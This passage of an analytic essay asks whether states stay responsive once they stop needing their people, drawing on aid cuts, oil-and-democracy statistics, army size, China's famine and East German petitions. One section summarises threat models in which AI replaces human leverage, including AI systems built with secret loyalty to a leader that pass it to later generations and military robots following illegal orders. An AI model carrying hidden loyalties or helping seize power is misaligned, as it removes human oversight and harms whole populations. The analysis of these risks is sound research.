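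Even people with leverage over the American government had only partial success. Baronijan's *Supporters of international aid outnumber opponents by nearly four to one* reports that half of Americans support government funding for aid groups and 15 percent oppose it, but probably few of them choose a president on this issue. Members of Congress, who vote on the budget, later agreed on $50 billion in foreign assistance, more than Trump had planned, according to a headline in Devex's *These 5 questions will define the future of aid in 2026*.

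A year after USAID closed, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in 16 countries how the end of most American humanitarian programs would affect their own nation. Many did not know, and many others expected harm. Someone who loses a food ration can report it immediately, but the effects of closing a vaccination program may take years to appear.

### Unheard and outweighed

A complaint to a well-meaning provider can fail because it never reaches the person making the decision, or because that person gives other considerations more weight. The complainant may not be able to tell which happened, since both can end in silence. Better channels help with the first problem, but solving the second requires the provider to have more money, different priorities or a reason to fear the complainants.

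In the Central African figures, the main problem seems to be that complaints go unheard, because three-quarters of recipients did not know how to make one. A complaint can also reach someone who has no power to act on it. Ugandan nurses can come to work on time, but they can't hire a doctor. An aid worker who hears that a family needs seeds may have a budget only for flour.

The aid cuts produced clearer cases in which agencies heard complaints but put other needs first. As money ran short, agencies gave priority to people in immediate danger and sharply reduced programs meant to make communities less dependent on aid. They knew that people in Chad had said they wanted more of that kind of help. An agency that can afford either to feed a starving child or to train a farmer may be right to feed the child, so its choice does not show that it ignored the farmer. *One year on* (2026) reports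 that leaders of local organizations told Accountability Lab about similar choices. Some had abandoned commitments to their communities and found this ethically painful, which suggests that they lacked money more than goodwill.

The Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less* (2026) reports that aid agencies in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, went eight months without meeting a single minimum humanitarian standard, such as liters of water per person per day, for 600,000 displaced people. Agencies can measure such shortfalls without waiting for complaints, so a better complaints hotline would probably not have fixed this one.

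CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 200 aid organizations, treats accountability to recipients as fundamentally a question of power. This helps explain why some complaints lose out to other priorities. It explains less well why others go unheard, since an agency that wants to reach the neediest has its own reasons to learn who they are.

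Those reasons can become stronger when money is short. Suppose 10 of the 100 families in a camp will starve without help. An agency that can feed all 100 will save those 10 without knowing who they are. If it can feed only 10 families and chooses them at random, it will save one of the 10 on average. With good information, it could save all 10. Information about other needs, such as schooling, becomes less useful when money is short, because the agency could not pay to meet them anyway.

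But the cuts also made it harder for agencies to find out who was worst off. By one estimate in the ALNAP study, up to 23 percent of humanitarian jobs disappeared in 2025, and 62 percent of recipients in the Central African survey had said they preferred to give feedback to aid workers in person. In *Surveying the Aid Ecosystem*, a George Washington University survey, more respondents said data systems had deteriorated than said they had improved, and respondents described similar damage to trust between aid organizations and communities. By October 2026 the UN was seeking $8 billion to reach the people most in need. *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin 2026) reported that the assessments and monitoring systems used to identify those people were at risk.

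## Statistics on states that stopped needing their people, and the argument from them to AI

Clinics and aid agencies may not depend on the people they serve, but they answer to governments and donors, whereas a state has no higher authority over it. Some states have found income that doesn't come from their people, and others have needed fewer soldiers or had less to fear from protest. Researchers have compared these states with others, and several writers have used the results to predict how AI will affect citizens' leverage.

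### Oil money and taxes

A rentier state funds itself with income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people's work. Pumping oil takes few workers, and much of the money goes straight to the government. If taxpayers have influence because governments need their money, people in rentier states should have less.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of the economy. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and the state's score five years earlier.

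An increase in oil exports of one standard deviation, a typical gap between countries, lowered the score by an estimated 0.49 points over five years. For a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports came to about 45 percent of the economy, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals, which also need few workers, had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This contrast fits the idea that people have influence when a ruler needs their work, since a government can't export coffee without many farmers.

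The effect was strongest in poor countries. Ross considered a hypothetical country of 20 million people with no oil exports that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

Ross also tried to find out how oil did this. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on people and firms, the effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and controlling for military spending by 6 percent. Taxes may be part of the explanation, but most of the effect remained unexplained.

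Oil states may also be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. In Ross's data, being in the Middle East was associated with a democracy score 3.65 points lower, more than twice the estimated effect of having as much oil as Kuwait. Allowing for region cut the oil estimate by about two-fifths. More damagingly, a footnote reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross used a method that in effect compares each country only with itself at other times.

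Haber and Menaldo (2011) developed this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, with some data going back to 1800. They reasoned that if oil helps autocrats, a country should become less democratic as its resource income rises. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found this pattern in eight, the opposite in 19, and no clear pattern in 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. They pointed out that most of those years provide little evidence, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced them to offer better terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent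 in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The leverage account would predict this timing, because oil doesn't free a ruler from taxpayers if a foreign company keeps the money. Many oil states also became more democratic after 1980, but the rest of the world was changing faster. Haber and Menaldo saw so little sign of an oil curse because they compared oil states with their own past.

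The size of the effect is much less certain. The table converts Ross's first estimate to the 0-to-100 scale of the later paper.

| Estimate | Increase in oil | Change in democracy score over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ross | One standard deviation in exports as a share of the economy | −4.9 |
| Andersen and Ross, if the effect of oil changed in 1980 | $2,618 of oil income per person | −1.0 |
| Andersen and Ross, if it changed in 1984 | $2,618 of oil income per person | −4.7 |

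The estimate is not very precise, since it grows almost fivefold when researchers move a date by four years. Andersen and Ross add that oil explained only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. They also say they can't prove nationalization was the cause, because good data on it don't exist.

These studies measure oil, but the theory is about where a government's money comes from. In *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) used better revenue figures for about 155 countries from 1990 to 2010. Governments with more non-tax revenue tended to be less democratic. Higher taxes did not reliably go with more democracy, and in some tests they went with less. In the published version (2018), they conclude that oil wealth works against democracy mainly through government revenue, and over the long term.

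The evidence that higher taxes make countries more democratic is weak, which suggests that people did not win their rights mainly by bargaining over taxes. Oil money may harm democracy mostly by paying for police and for favors to supporters. If so, a government that earned a fortune from AI could become as independent of its people as one that had abolished taxes, even if it kept taxing them.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general, but they agree more that it helps autocrats already in power. Schmoll and Swenson find substantial evidence for this in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, as did Ross (2015) when he reviewed the hundreds of studies that followed his own.

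### Soldiers

Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) covers the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply enormous forces. They shrank in the late twentieth century, as weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made large armies less useful. The French Revolution, often credited with creating the mass army, seems to have had little effect on army size.

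Rulers may have given people the vote partly in return for serving in these armies. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on how democracies arise and what automation could do to them, Von Knebel (2026) notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. A ruler can promise soldiers pensions and break the promise after the war, but soldiers who can vote have a way to make the government keep its word.

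Wars also raised taxes and increased the demand for workers, so we can't tell from the timing whether the need for soldiers in particular won people the vote. More soldiers don't always mean more rights, either. In Ross's data for 1985 to 1995, states with more soldiers relative to their workforce were less democratic. But an army that protects a dictator in peacetime may differ from millions of conscripts whom a government must persuade to risk their lives.

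The period after mass armies shrank provides better evidence. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Americans kept the vote. Over the next two decades many other countries became democratic, although the great powers needed fewer soldiers. People can evidently keep their political rights after a government stops needing them as soldiers, at least while it still needs them as workers and taxpayers.

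### Revolt

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, although Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the British vote in 1832, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The doubt rests partly on the fact that countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people under Muammar Gaddafi, yet removing him still took help from NATO's air force.

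Guns are a poor measure of the threat, however. Crowds and strikes can bring down a government if its soldiers refuse to shoot, and even a failed revolt can badly damage a ruler. It would be more useful to know what happens when a government gets better at preventing protest.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) combines records of protests in China with records of what local governments bought from facial recognition companies. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, the researchers used changes in the weather, because people protest more in some conditions than in others. Weather that favored protest led to less of it in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The companies that won these contracts later developed more new products for both the government and private customers, so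 repression helped to improve the technology.

The study covers local protests, most of which posed no danger to the regime, and it doesn't show whether people became more content or just more afraid. These limits hardly matter for the leverage of ordinary complaints. The Chinese regulators who responded to public complaints about pollution seem to have done so because they feared unrest, and cameras that prevent unrest would remove that reason. The regime could also lose information. In Lorentzen's model, it tolerates small protests because they show which local governments are behaving badly, and it's hard to tell with a camera which protests are useful to the regime and which it should fear.

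Technology could also help rebels. Some analysts expect autonomous weapons to spread to private groups within the next two decades. Von Knebel points out that this might restore some fear of revolt, but it would also give the weapons to people who want to use them for other purposes.

### Knowledge as leverage

To tax a harvest, a ruler has to know how large it was. In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) studied which rulers governed with a council, using a standard sample of societies that anthropologists use for comparisons. Councils were more common where the quality of farmland varied a lot over short distances, which made it hard for a ruler to judge what each place had produced. Rulers whose officials could measure production seem to have had less need of a council.

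Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. The villagers need 30 sacks to live on, so they can spare 70 in a good year and 10 in a bad one. A ruler who can't tell which year it is and always demands 70 gets 70 in good years and nothing in bad ones, when the villagers flee, for an average of 35. Always demanding 10 would bring in only 10. A ruler who knew the harvest could take 70 in good years and 10 in bad ones, for an average of 40.

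The knowledge is therefore worth 5 sacks a year to the ruler. If a village council will report honestly in return for a say in how the ruler spends the grain, the ruler should agree as long as it loses less than 5 sacks a year by sharing the decision. Now suppose an inspector can measure the harvest for 1 sack. The ruler will no longer give up more than 1 sack's worth of power for the council's report. If a satellite can measure the harvest for almost nothing, the council can get almost no say in return for its report.

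Knowledge that a ruler needs and can't get elsewhere thus gives people leverage, because they can withhold it. This differs from information-only voice, such as reporting a poisoned well. People who don't report the well suffer most themselves, so the ruler doesn't have to offer them anything for the report. Villagers who refuse to reveal their harvest lose much less, and may even gain.

Better monitoring removes this leverage even when the ruler still needs the grain. Soviet central planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, a problem von Knebel counts among the traditional weaknesses of autocracies. AI may be able to process that information. This could help a well-meaning government find out what people need, but it would also mean that a government without goodwill no longer had to ask them.

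Ahmed and Stasavage found correlations across very different societies, most of them small. These correlations can't show that any particular ruler set up a council to learn about harvests. But they suggest that consultation began partly as a convenience for rulers, who could give it up when they found a more convenient alternative.

### How AI could remove all of it

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to a world in which AI slowly takes over people's work. Its starting point is that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Wages have made up around 60 percent of American national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. We have never seen an economy without human workers, so it is easy to forget how much depends on them.

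Competition could push companies and governments to replace people with AI even if nobody wants power over others. If AI can do most work better and for less money, companies that keep human workers will lose out to those that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. A country that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't, so leaders who replace them can reasonably say they had no choice.

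Tax revenue then comes mainly from the profits of AI, and the government, like that of a rentier state, has less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or encourage them to start businesses. But even an oil monarchy needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives. AI could replace them, and AI surveillance could allow the government to stop protests before they began. If AI also drafted the laws and decided cases, the law might become too complicated for people to use without another AI's help.

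*Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that the state could keep people comfortable by taxing AI profits and sharing them out, but argues that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who once funded their government would depend on its payments, so it would gain leverage over them as they lost theirs. An official could threaten to cut off a protester's income, and the protester would have no taxes to withhold in response.

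Suppose AI were privately owned and a few companies kept most of the profits, as the foreign oil companies did before the 1970s. In the terms of the bargaining game, the government would then be dependent on those companies and autonomous from nearly everyone else.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a faster route, in which a small group or a single person deliberately seizes power. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fight and do manual work. These systems could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation even dictators need, and the systems could all be loyal to one leader. Strikes and civil disobedience would have little effect, and the leader could eventually replace even those who helped with the coup.

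This loyalty could come about through careless design. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival buys military robots in a hurry. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first if they conflict. The robots then follow some illegal orders, although nobody planned a coup when they were built. In other scenarios the loyalty is secret. For example, a company's chief executive could have AI systems build it into the next generation, which could pass it on to later generations and finally to the systems that run an army.

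Many of the proposed safeguards try to recreate an old obstacle to seizing power, the need to get enough people to cooperate. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. For the same purpose, Anthropic instructs its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

AI is also unlikely to take everyone's leverage at once. Von Knebel notes that skilled people are still a bottleneck in AI development, and that countries compete hard for them. So for a time, a government might depend on a few thousand engineers and technicians while needing hardly anyone else. They could use their position to protect other people, but they may just protect themselves, as owners of mobile capital often have.

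### What human-run states can show

The oil studies support part of this argument. They suggest that an autocratic government is less likely to give up power when it has a large income that doesn't depend on its people. But every country in the data still needed many people. Brunei was the most oil-reliant state on Ross's list, with fuel exports equal to 48 percent of its economy, and it still needed people to run the ministries and serve in the army.

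Removing one source of leverage can therefore have a very different effect from removing all of them. Suppose a policy is worth 1 to a ruler, and that citizens could respond by withholding taxes worth 0.6, refusing military service worth 0.7, and rebelling, which would lose the ruler another 0.7. The ruler would lose 2 in total, so the ruler doesn't adopt the policy. If oil revenue replaced the taxes, the loss would fall to 1.4, which is still enough to deter the ruler, and a researcher would see no effect of oil. If machines then replaced the soldiers, the loss would fall to 0.7, and the ruler would adopt the policy.

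In this example, a weak statistical link between oil and autocracy would be falsely reassuring. It could also be wrong to expect harm. A ruler with enough goodwill to count the policy's harm to citizens as a loss of 1.2 would reject the policy even after it stopped needing their taxes, soldiers and consent. A study of oil states can't distinguish these two rulers while citizens still have other leverage over both.

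Human rulers also differ from an AI, so oil states could be worse or better than a state under AI. A king with oil money may spend it on his relatives or on buying off rivals, while an AI may have no relatives or rivals. But a king has grown up among people, needs their company and will die. Any of these may restrain him, and they may not apply to an AI.

The studies also measure democracy, which is only loosely related to whether a ruler listens. An autocrat may respond to a complaint about a broken water main and still refuse to hold an election. Low democracy scores in oil states show that people there have less power to remove their rulers, but not that rulers ignore complaints that carry only information. Testing that would require measuring mistakes and corrections directly.

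### People who produce nothing

Rich countries already support many people who don't work, including children, pensioners and seriously ill people. Pensioners are evidence that governments don't look after only the people they need, because politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

Pensioners can vote, and so can their children, who would have to support them if the state didn't. Workers also expect to grow old themselves. Today's dependents live among people who still have leverage, share their interests and often love them. We can't infer from their treatment how a government would treat a population in which nobody had leverage.

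Foreign aid is a closer test. Rich countries give it, which suggests they have some goodwill towards people who have little to offer them. But the American cuts of 2025 show how quickly a government can withdraw support from people who can't vote it out.

The Gulf monarchies are perhaps the hardest case for the leverage argument, because their citizens pay little tax and have little say in government, yet many of them live well. Von Knebel suggests that a government with automated labor might imitate these states and provide basic services to strengthen its hold on power, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all because they would have popular support.

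That would be a fairly comfortable future, but it assumes that the ruler still values popular support. Ross describes this kind of spending as a way to reduce pressure for democracy, and a ruler has no reason to reduce pressure that can't hurt it. Foreign workers do much of the labor in the Gulf, but governments there can deport them, and they generally get far less than citizens. This may be because citizens could cause more trouble, or because rulers care more about their own nationals. If the first explanation is right, people under an AI ruler would be in the position of the foreign workers, except that nobody would need their labor.

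### Votes, laws and Norway

Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. If states first granted the vote in return for military service, it has survived the end of conscription in many countries. In Ross's data, a state's political system five years earlier strongly predicted its present one. Andersen and Ross cite other research that found oil helped autocracies survive but had no effect, on average, on countries that were already democratic.

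Norway, the usual example, was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014. They initially found evidence that oil harmed democracy, but it disappeared once they accounted for earlier institutions that favored democracy. More recently, Guyana discovered an enormous amount of oil. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that this has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics in the way the theory suggests.

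Oil may even help democracy in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* summarizes work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. One possible reason is that the rich have less to fear from voters if oil can pay for schools and pensions. One of von Knebel's main worries is that automation will increase inequality and make the rich more hostile to democracy, because they would have more to lose from redistribution. That worry would be smaller if the state received most of the income from AI, but it would remain if private owners received it, because voters could then pay for public services only by taxing them.

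These cases are good evidence that a government does not necessarily abandon its citizens as soon as it finds another source of money. They also suggest that a country is probably safer building strong institutions before machines make its people unnecessary than trying to build them afterwards.

But Norway never stopped needing its people. Its fuel exports were 13 percent of the economy in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait, and the government continued to tax Norwegians and rely on their work. Norway's laws also bound the government because Norwegian judges, police officers and civil servants were willing to enforce them. If AI systems took over those jobs, the same laws would protect people only as long as the systems, or whoever controlled them, continued to enforce them.

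A constitution can also fail while people still staff the state. According to research that von Knebel cites, only about one in five democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown. Automation would remove some of the obstacles that have stopped this process in the past, such as officials who resign and soldiers who stay in their barracks.

### When support becomes cheap

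AI could make the world so productive that keeping everyone in comfort would take only a tiny share of output. Even a ruler with very little goodwill might then provide this. *Gradual Disempowerment* allows for this possibility, in which people keep a good standard of living but lose their say over the economy.

Whether this happens depends on what the ruler gives up. People need land, energy and materials, and a more productive economy has more uses for those resources. Suppose the land that feeds a population would produce 1 unit of output if the ruler gave it to machines. Staying alive is worth 1,000 to the people, and a ruler with goodwill of 0.05 counts that as 50. Because 50 is more than 1, the ruler lets them keep the land.

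If the machines became a hundred times as productive, the same land would produce 100 units, which is more than 50, so the ruler would take it. The people would lose the land because it had become more valuable for something else, even though their share of total output had not changed and they needed no more than before.

The result changes again if the machines can also feed people from a hundredth of the land. The ruler would then give up only 1 unit, as at the start, and would let them stay. The result also changes if the ruler cares less about each extra unit as it gets richer. A ruler with 10,000 units may care little about another 100, but one that values every unit equally would want them as much as its first 100.

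A ruler with no goodwill would take the land in every version of this example, unless people were useful to it in some other way. Abundance can let a ruler with a little goodwill do more for people, but it can't replace that goodwill.

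## Historical records: famine in China and petitions in East Germany

Historical records sometimes show a single mistake and whether anyone corrected it, which statistics on whole countries rarely do. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed more people than any other in history. About half a year before the worst of the famine, a senior minister warned Mao Zedong about the policies that were causing it.

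In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years. Peasants worked in huge communes and ate in communal kitchens. They could not keep their own grain or move away. Each autumn the government took part of the harvest to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and build up reserves. Local officials reported record harvests, many of them false. In 1959 the harvest per person fell by 15 percent, yet the government took a share about 28 percent higher than the year before. Estimates of deaths from the famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

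### Hunger where the harvest was best

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that the countryside had enough food to prevent mass starvation even after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest. About 2,329 calories a day remained for each rural person, almost three times the 804 they estimated people needed to stay alive. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person.

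Their explanation is that the government fixed each region's deliveries in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. A made-up example with two equally large villages shows how this could starve the better farmers. The figures are units of grain per person.

| | Productive village | Poor village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 150 |
| Fixed delivery to the state | 180 | 30 |
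| Grain the planners expect to leave | 120 | 120 |
| Actual harvest, one-fifth smaller | 240 | 120 |
| Grain actually left | 60 | 90 |

If people need 70 units to survive, the productive village starves, although it grew twice as much as the poor one. Taking 170 units from it instead of 180 would have saved everyone.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Another study they cite attributes about 16 percent to the political radicalism of provincial leaders, who handed over more grain as a result.

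Much of this harm was done by mistake, even if we assume the government cared about peasants only as workers. It had meant to leave them enough food to farm productively, so accurate harvest reports would have served its own aims. But the reports had to arrive before the grain left, and someone needed the authority to change the deliveries. Weak administration and political tension made both difficult.

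### The letter at Lushan

In July 1959 the Communist Party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. In Time's *No Dissent*, a participant recalls that the mood was upbeat at first and that the leaders seemed likely to moderate their policies. Then the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter that politely pointed out the shortcomings of the Great Leap (Peng 1959). Mao circulated the letter among the top leaders, who denounced Peng and removed him from power.

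In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao told his critics that the masses still supported the Party. He mentioned a commune that had received 3,000 visitors a day, but visits to a famous commune were weak evidence of what peasants elsewhere had to eat. He also complained that people who now criticized had uttered "not a murmur" at earlier conferences.

They had good reason to be quiet. In 1957 Mao had invited criticism of the Party, which then punished around half a million people as "rightists". Peng soon learned that criticism was dangerous. In September he wrote again, this time thanking Mao and the other leaders for their "patience in educating and helping me". The letter appears with a note by Mao (1959).

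The Party hunted for others who shared Peng's views and pushed the Great Leap harder. It collected the 1959 harvest around November, four months after Peng's letter, and deaths peaked in early 1960. According to Meng and colleagues, the government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It then sent workers from the cities back to the villages, partly to prevent another fall in production. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and used up 30 million tons of reserves.

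There was still time to act on Peng's letter, and there was grain. We can't be sure that a friendlier reception would have saved most of the victims, because Peng criticized the campaign in general and did not tell Mao which villages would starve. But his purge made it dangerous for anyone else to supply those details.

In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the Party, told a conference of 7,000 officials that quite a few points in Peng's letter were factually correct and that Peng had done nothing wrong by writing to Mao. Liu said the leaders had punished Peng because he led a secret faction with foreign connections and was plotting to take over the Party. Others who had made similar criticisms "had a right to say these things", he said, because they had no faction. The official edition of Liu's works leaves out this passage, which Schoenhals and Stone (1990) translate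 in *More Edited Records*.

The charge that Peng had colluded with the Soviet Union was probably false. Schoenhals and Stone cite a historian who considers him almost certainly innocent. They also point out that Liu's argument was convenient, because it kept Mao's support while allowing other critics to return. Still, it shows what Liu thought would justify a purge to officials. In the bargaining models, a complaint works because the person making it could hurt the ruler. But Peng was a marshal with friends in the army, and the suspicion that he could hurt Mao gave Mao a reason to treat his information as an attack. A peasant with the same facts would not have threatened Mao, but would have had more trouble getting a letter to him.

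### Sen on famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that famines are caused mainly by how food is distributed rather than by an overall shortage. Meng and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this, although the details differ. In the Bengal famine of 1943, rural laborers could not afford food from places that had plenty, whereas in China there was no legal market in which to buy it.

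Sen is better known for his later claim that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. A free press tells the government that people are starving, while elections and an opposition give it a reason to care. China had neither, and Mao told the 1962 conference that without democracy the leaders would not know what was happening below them. Sen observed that Mao had thought only of the information democracy provides and ignored the pressure it puts on governments.

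Critics of Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies have offered counterexamples, including Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Far fewer people died in these crises than in China, and Sen's defenders can reply that they were not true famines or that the democracy was not functioning. The second reply risks making the claim impossible to disprove, since any democracy that lets people starve could be said not to function. Sen and Jean Drèze also acknowledged that Indian democracy had been much worse at ending ordinary malnutrition than at preventing famine. Malnutrition kills people steadily and rarely makes headlines.

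Most democracies have both a free press and elections, so we can't use Sen's rule to work out which of them prevents famines. Ireland in the 1840s helps separate the two. Newspapers reported the famine there in detail, and Ireland had members in the British Parliament, but very few of the starving could vote. In 1847 the government closed its public works and then its soup kitchens, although the famine was not over. About a million people died. British officials knew about the famine, but many believed that relief would make the Irish dependent, so they may have had mistaken beliefs as well as too little goodwill.

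### How fear changes a report

Mao had worsened his own case of what the political economist Ronald Wintrobe named the "dictator's dilemma". The more a dictator can hurt people, the more reason they have to seem loyal, so the dictator can't tell who really is. Repression therefore gives the dictator more power but less security, because a plot or an uprising could come without warning.

The economist Timur Kuran studied the same problem from the citizens' side. He used the term "preference falsification" for people hiding what they want because saying it is dangerous or embarrassing. Suppose one person in a town would protest alone, a second would join once one person was protesting, a third once two were, and so on. Eventually the whole town would protest. Now suppose that in another town, the second person waits for two protesters instead of one. The first protester would stay alone. Before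 the protest, both towns would look equally quiet to the ruler, and the townspeople might not know which kind they lived in.

Officials who fear their superiors also distort facts that have nothing to do with loyalty. Suppose five levels of officials each add only 10 percent to the harvest figure they receive, because none wants to look worse than a neighbor. The capital then receives a figure of 161 for a harvest of 100. If the government takes 30 percent of the reported harvest, it takes 48 and leaves the village with 52, when it meant to take 30 and leave 70.

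After the famine, the central government blamed local leaders for the inflated figures and let peasants punish some of them. The local leaders were partly to blame, but they had exaggerated under pressure from the center, which praised large harvests and was suspicious of small ones.

### A million petitions a year

East Germany had a much better system for hearing complaints. Discontented East Germans could leave through West Berlin until the Wall closed that route in August 1961, and some three million people had left the country since 1949. People who could not leave or safely protest could still write an *Eingabe*, a petition about almost anything to almost any office. According to *Eingaben* (1983), an entry in an official handbook, the office had to reach a decision within four weeks.

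Mühlberg (1999), in *Informelle Konfliktbewältigung*, estimates that East Germany's roughly 17 million people wrote about a million petitions a year. The total is uncertain because he extrapolated it from a few districts whose figures survive. Most petitions went to local offices. The head of state (the president, then the State Council from 1960) received more than 2.6 million between 1952 and 1989.

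Housing was the most common subject for most of that time. In Leipzig, for example, it came up in 31 percent of the new petitions the district's Party leadership received in 1980, according to a report in *Das Recht der Beschwerde* (German History in Documents and Images). Some people complained about shortages of butter, furniture or spare parts, or about waiting up to 18 years for a car. In the 1980s more and more petitioners protested that the authorities had refused to let them visit the West. By 1988 the State Council was receiving more petitions about this than about housing.

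Mühlberg found one set of figures, from 1988, on what happened to petitions sent to the State Council. When the Council passed a petition on, it normally sent it to the office responsible.

| Subject | Passed on | Decided in the citizen's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Building and repairs | 58% | 46% |
| Housing allocation | 65% | 40% |
| Trade and supplies | 47% | 28% |
| Legal matters | 34% | 18% |
| Travel | 0.8% | 0.3% |
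| All petitions | 28% | 17% |

A petition about a leaking roof therefore had a fair chance of success, while a request to visit an aunt in Hamburg had almost none. The leak was often the result of a mistake that officials were willing to fix. The government restricted travel on purpose, because it feared people would not come back and lacked the foreign currency to let everyone go. It could learn nothing from more petitions except how much people hated the policy.

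The State Council's own report gave a much higher success rate of 61.5 percent, because the Council counted only the petitions it had passed on. For travel petitions, the reported rate was 34.6 percent. Even without any falsified numbers, a leader who read only this report could have thought that a third of the people who complained about travel got what they wanted.

Even sympathetic officials often had nothing to give. The report for 1988 described how the entire staff of a housing office in East Berlin had resigned because they could no longer bear to send pensioners off to find their own cement. The report contained no offer of cement or workers, and no plan. Flats were so scarce that a successful petition may often have just moved one family ahead of another in the queue.

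Petitions may sometimes have changed policy as well. Schmidt investigates whether the many housing petitions of the early 1970s helped to change East German housing policy. This is plausible, since the government then began building on a large scale, but it also had ideological reasons to do so. Mühlberg adds an economic reason, which is that the leaders hoped contented people would work harder.

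The petitioners also had some leverage. Mühlberg describes letters whose writers threatened to apply to leave the country, go to a higher authority, refuse their civic duties or make the matter public. His figures don't show how often petitions without threats succeeded.

### Why officials were glad to get complaints

Some Communist officials saw frequent complaints as a sign of trust, since people write to an office only if they think it might help. Dimitrov (2014), in *What the Party Wanted to Know*, studied the files of the Bulgarian Communist Party and found that its leaders used complaints to spot failing policies, track corruption and measure trust. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Dimitrov said he had expected complaints to rise as Communist governments approached collapse, but that they fell. Officials took the fall as a sign that people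 had lost trust and might protest in the streets instead. Xi Zhongxun, a Chinese leader and the father of Xi Jinping, likewise said that more complaints meant more trust. China still maintains large complaint systems.

This resembles the babbling equilibrium of the cheap-talk models, but the East German figures don't fully fit. Petitions to the State Council fell from about 102,000 in 1961 to 40,000 in 1973, and the state survived for another sixteen years. Mühlberg thinks life had improved for much of that time, though a new law may also have kept some housing petitions out of the count. The number then rose from 58,000 in 1985 to 134,000 in 1989, as the state was losing its people's trust.

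Part of the answer may be that people gave up on local offices first. In Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, the share of petitions to the city that concerned trade and supplies halved in 1988, while petitions to the State Council on the same subject were rising. A ruler who sees complaints fall would therefore need other evidence to tell whether people are content, have despaired, or are writing to somebody else.

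Dimitrov considers complaints more reliable than surveillance, because people who ask for a flat or an unpaid pension have no reason to pretend they are satisfied. Schroeder cautions that people always write petitions for a purpose, and that petitions do not directly show what they think. Both can be right, since someone who asks for a flat probably wants one but may exaggerate how damp the present one is and profess a love of socialism they do not feel. Petitions are therefore better evidence of what people lack than of how badly they need it or how loyal they are.

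The East German leaders had plenty of this evidence. The State Council began recording petitions by computer in the early 1970s and logged about 840,000 between 1979 and 1989, according to Elsner's *Das „EDV-Eingaben-Projekt“ des Staatsrates der DDR* (1999). Its staff regularly reported what people were complaining about and where. Dimitrov concludes that Eastern European governments knew in the late 1980s how unpopular they were. They could no longer afford to buy off the discontented, and too many people had lost their fear for the police to target only a few. Unlike the leaders at Lushan, who had rejected a warning, these governments had a great many warnings and couldn't or wouldn't do what people asked.

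### When leaving helped people protest

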